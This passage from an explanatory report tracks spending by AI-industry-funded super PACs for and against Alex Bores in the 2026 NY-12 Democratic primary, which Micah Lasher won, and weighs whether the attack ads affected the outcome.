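Think Big seems to have reported nothing on the race in April. The Campaign Legal Center searched the FEC's data on 30 April, and the total in its complaint was still just over $2.4 million. Think Big went back on the air in May, according to Politico's *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026). It started a new advertisement in the week of 11 May and by 19 May had booked $350,000 of advertising for the month. Under the 48-hour rule, its reports on the race probably resumed in mid-May.

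In the table below, the figures for 10 and 11 June are from Think Big's reports, with the December 2025 payment added. The 17 June figure is from an Associated Press article, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The rest are from Transformer.

| Date | Total against Bores | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | $2.42 million | |
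| 4 June | $4.17 million | $1.75 million |
| 10 June, before that evening's report | $6.31 million | $2.14 million |
| 11 June | $6.67 million | $0.36 million |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Final | $8.16 million | $0.6 million |

The total rose fastest in early June, when Think Big reported about $2.14 million in six days, nearly as much as in the whole winter. Some of those reports may have reached the FEC just before 4 June if the tracker lagged behind the filings.

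The four payments against Bores that Think Big reported on 10 and 11 June came to $357,284.99, most of it for cable and streaming, and brought the 2026 total to $6,552,670.30. The one mail payment, reported on 11 June, was within $5 of what the committee paid for a mailing in early February, so it probably bought another mailing of about the same size.

Each running total in these two reports equals the previous one plus the new payment, so Think Big filed nothing else on the race between them. The 11 June report apparently gives the wrong candidate's name for two other payments. It names Representative Ritchie Torres, but the district number and running total are those of Joseph Morelle, another New York Democrat. Sorting the payments by candidate name would put these two in the wrong race.

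Think Big reported roughly $1.5 million more after 11 June, nearly all of it before the polls closed. On the night of the primary, the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) put the spending above $8 million, so later reports could have added at most about $160,000.

The final figure is 82 percent of the $10 million that Bores said the network had pledged to spend. Adding all of Think Big's operating expenses up to late April would raise it to $9.89 million, but the committee was active in so many races that it is very unlikely all of those expenses concerned Bores. Overhead after April could still have made up the rest of the $10 million.

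### "Bought and sold"

Think Big started another advertisement about Palantir in mid-May, this time questioning why Bores had left the company. By June the committee was also attacking him over his supporters' money.

On 4 June the local channel PIX11 broadcast a debate between the candidates. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores. The first, from Think Big, claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. This presumably referred to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, and its investors, because Think Big had been arguing for weeks that Bores was beholden to them.

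As reporters described them, neither of these advertisements argued against regulating AI, and the second mentioned the AI industry only as a source of money.

Bores complained during the debate about "incessant text and mailers and TV ads". The 11 June report confirms that Think Big was still sending mail but doesn't show what the mail said. Neither June report lists text messages about Bores, but the second lists some for other candidates.

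The "bought and sold" charge was partly fair. By 4 June outside groups had spent $5.50 million supporting Bores, more than Think Big had spent against him, and much of that money came from people or groups with ties to Anthropic. But the phrase implies that he took his positions in return for the money, and the timing is evidence against that. The earliest payment supporting him in Transformer's tracker is dated 13 February 2026, eight weeks after Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

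Think Big had paid for more than $1.1 million of attacks on Bores before any super PAC in the tracker spent anything to support him. That sequence undercuts Leading the Future's claim to Janssen (2026), for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war.

Vlasto had a better case when he pointed to direct donations, saying that Anthropic's investors had helped fund the launch of Bores's campaign. Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000 by early June, according to Transformer, more than employees of any other AI company it lists. OpenAI employees had given him $57,500, even though their company's president was helping to pay for the attacks.

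Bores's rivals took up Think Big's argument, so voters heard it from other candidates as well as through paid advertising. In the debate, Lasher said that Bores was telling voters only "half the story" about AI money, and Schlossberg later told Bores that he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Bores answered that his opponents were repeating "Trump disinformation", and that the race was "one ideology versus another", not a fight between two companies. His allies ran ads about the attacks. In one, which aired during the debate, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that "Trump's megadonors" had designed to destroy Bores.

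### Who paid to support Bores

Three super PACs had reported spending for Bores by early June:

| Committee | Spent for Bores by 4 June | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $3.01 million | Public First Action and Public First |
| You Can Push Back | $1.90 million | Chris Larsen |
| Dream NYC | $581,549 | Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee |

Jobs and Democracy PAC belongs to a network that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, set up to counter Leading the Future. Public First and Public First Action supplied $19.45 million of the $20.74 million the PAC had raised for all its races by the end of September, according to Transformer. Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, gave another $100,000.

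Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. Carson told Brown and colleagues that the group had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations, so it was not simply Anthropic's tool. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists that $30 million as coming from undisclosed sources, which makes Carson's account hard to check. Leading the Future called the groups behind Bores "dark money", and the label is fair for this part of the funding.

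Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending grew even faster than Think Big's. Its 10 June report gives a running total of $3.90 million for the race. A week later the Associated Press put the total at more than $6 million, and by the day after the primary it was around $11 million, according to the West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026).

Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has also invested in Anthropic, had given You Can Push Back all but $1,500 of the $3,515,911.93 it had raised by the end of May, according to the committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). He said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". He presumably meant threats from Leading the Future.

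Dream NYC was smaller. Ziegler had given it $290,000 by the end of March, or 72 percent of what it had raised, and Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street had given $100,000, according to Transformer.

Guardrails Alliance, the last of the known entrants, had little to do with Anthropic. It registered in May with money from two national unions of teachers and professors, the Working Families Party and other progressive groups, according to Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*. It bought its first advertisements on 18 June and told voters in one of them that "AI oligarchs" were spending millions to buy the seat. Citation Needed lists two purchases by the group for Bores around that date, totaling an estimated $285,000.

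### Why the published totals differ

News reports put the spending for Bores at figures from $10 million to $19 million, mainly because they were published at different times. The total was $5.50 million on 4 June and had more than tripled three weeks later, so an article could be out of date within days. Janssen used the $10 million figure on the day of the primary, but it came from the Associated Press article of 17 June.

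Reporters also counted different groups. The Associated Press reported $10 million in spending by groups that Anthropic partly funded and counted Larsen's $3.5 million separately. Janssen attributed the whole $10 million to Public First Action, although the Associated Press had put that network's share at just over $6 million. The West Side Spirit's $11 million covers the Public First network alone. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), published three days after the vote, reports $19 million for all the super PACs that favor stronger AI safety rules. Leading the Future's own count was $21 million across five super PACs.

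The known figures for individual committees add up to about $15.4 million, roughly $3.6 million short of $19 million. They consist of the $11 million from Public First's network, all of Larsen's money, Dream NYC's early June total and the two Guardrails Alliance purchases. The rest would have to come from later spending by the smaller committees or from groups not listed here.

The totals for Bores, like Think Big's total, leave out operating expenses. You Can Push Back had spent $2.94 million by the end of May, but only $1,899,600 of that appears in the candidate totals. The committee classed the other $1.04 million as operating expenses, including $350,000 for "field program consulting" and $250,000 for "campaign consulting". A tally of independent expenditures would therefore omit more than a third of its spending, even though the committee's only purpose may have been to help Bores.

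### Bloomberg's money for Lasher

Michael Bloomberg was the only donor to Stand For New York, a super PAC that supported Lasher. The PAC had spent about $4.3 million when Think Big's total was still about $2.4 million, according to AI Directory. Rogelberg puts Bloomberg's contribution at $10 million.

This money seems to be missing from the widely quoted total of $27 million for the race, since the AI groups alone spent that much, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. If Stand For New York spent everything Bloomberg gave, outside groups spent about $37 million.

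The AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, but Bloomberg's money and Think Big's together came to about $18 million, nearly as much as the groups supporting Bores spent. Think Big was not working for Lasher, and its attacks could have helped any of Bores's rivals, but Lasher was best placed to benefit.

### The result

The Associated Press called the race for Lasher shortly after 10 p.m. on 23 June. The table compares the AP's count, when 85 percent of the vote was in, to a poll for Public First Action that Transformer published in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. The article put Think Big's spending at $1.95 million, which dates the article to early March.

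| Candidate | Early March poll | Primary night, 85% counted |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 39% |
| Alex Bores | 20% | 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 10.8% |
| George Conway | 13% | 6.1% |

The West Side Spirit's unofficial tally, published the next morning, put Bores at 34 percent. Certified shares may differ slightly from both counts, but Lasher's margin was about four or five points.

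### Did the attacks work?

The timing gives some support to the idea that Think Big's late spending contributed to Bores's loss. Two internal polls from mid-May, one for Conway's campaign and one for a super PAC backing Bores, had Bores narrowly ahead. Conway's campaign had no obvious reason to exaggerate a rival's lead, so its poll deserves more weight. Think Big then reported up to $5.7 million more in spending, and Bores lost.

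Many voters were undecided in May, and the groups supporting Bores outspent Think Big in the last weeks of the race. They reported roughly $13.5 million after 4 June, against Think Big's $4 million. If the volume of advertising alone had decided the race, Bores should have gained ground.

Some people on both sides thought the attacks had helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the "backlash" brought him within a few thousand votes of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Calvin's group favors AI regulation, so he had a reason to say this. Chris Coffey, a Democratic strategist who supported Lasher, had less reason to, but he told Politico in May that he had sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group was "in cahoots" with Bores, who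 now had a national platform and was better known in the district than ever.

This seems right about the winter. By early March, Think Big had spent almost $2 million, about three times what Bores's supporters had, and he was still level with the leaders in the poll for Public First Action. The attacks also brought in money, since Larsen said they were why he got involved. However, a little-known candidate normally gains support during a campaign, and nobody can say how Bores would have done if Think Big had ignored him.

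Lasher's other advantages may have mattered more than either effect. Nadler, who had held the seat for 34 years, and Governor Hochul both supported him. His base was on the West Side, which Politico described as far more politically powerful than Bores's East Side. Between March and June, Schlossberg and Conway together lost about 14 points in the available figures. Lasher gained 20 and Bores gained 15, so Lasher may have been the more acceptable choice for voters who gave up on the other two.

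Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that he doubted AI was a top priority for voters. A national survey by Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. The survey is weaker evidence about a Manhattan primary in which candidates had argued about AI for months.

The most plausible account combines these explanations. The early attacks probably made Bores a stronger candidate, and Lasher's endorsements and Bloomberg's money helped Lasher win over voters who decided late. The June attacks may have lost Bores some votes, but without independent polls from before and after the attacks, nobody can tell whether he would have won without them.

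The campaign failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. Carson had said a week before the vote that his side would "win either way". The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other politicians, though its outcome on that measure is mixed. Bores lost, but legislators could see that a sponsor of AI rules had attracted $19 million in support. Kovacevich thought both sides were sending such signals and doubted there would be another race like it soon.

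Bores conceded within minutes of the call. When someone in the crowd began to boo Lasher's name, he cut them off with a laugh and praised Lasher as a dedicated public servant. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big A.I. companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

When Axios asked Vlasto about Bores's defeat, he said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the result. A simpler explanation is that Lasher was almost certain to be in Congress by January, and a group that wants a federal AI law had little to gain from boasting that it had helped elect a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act.
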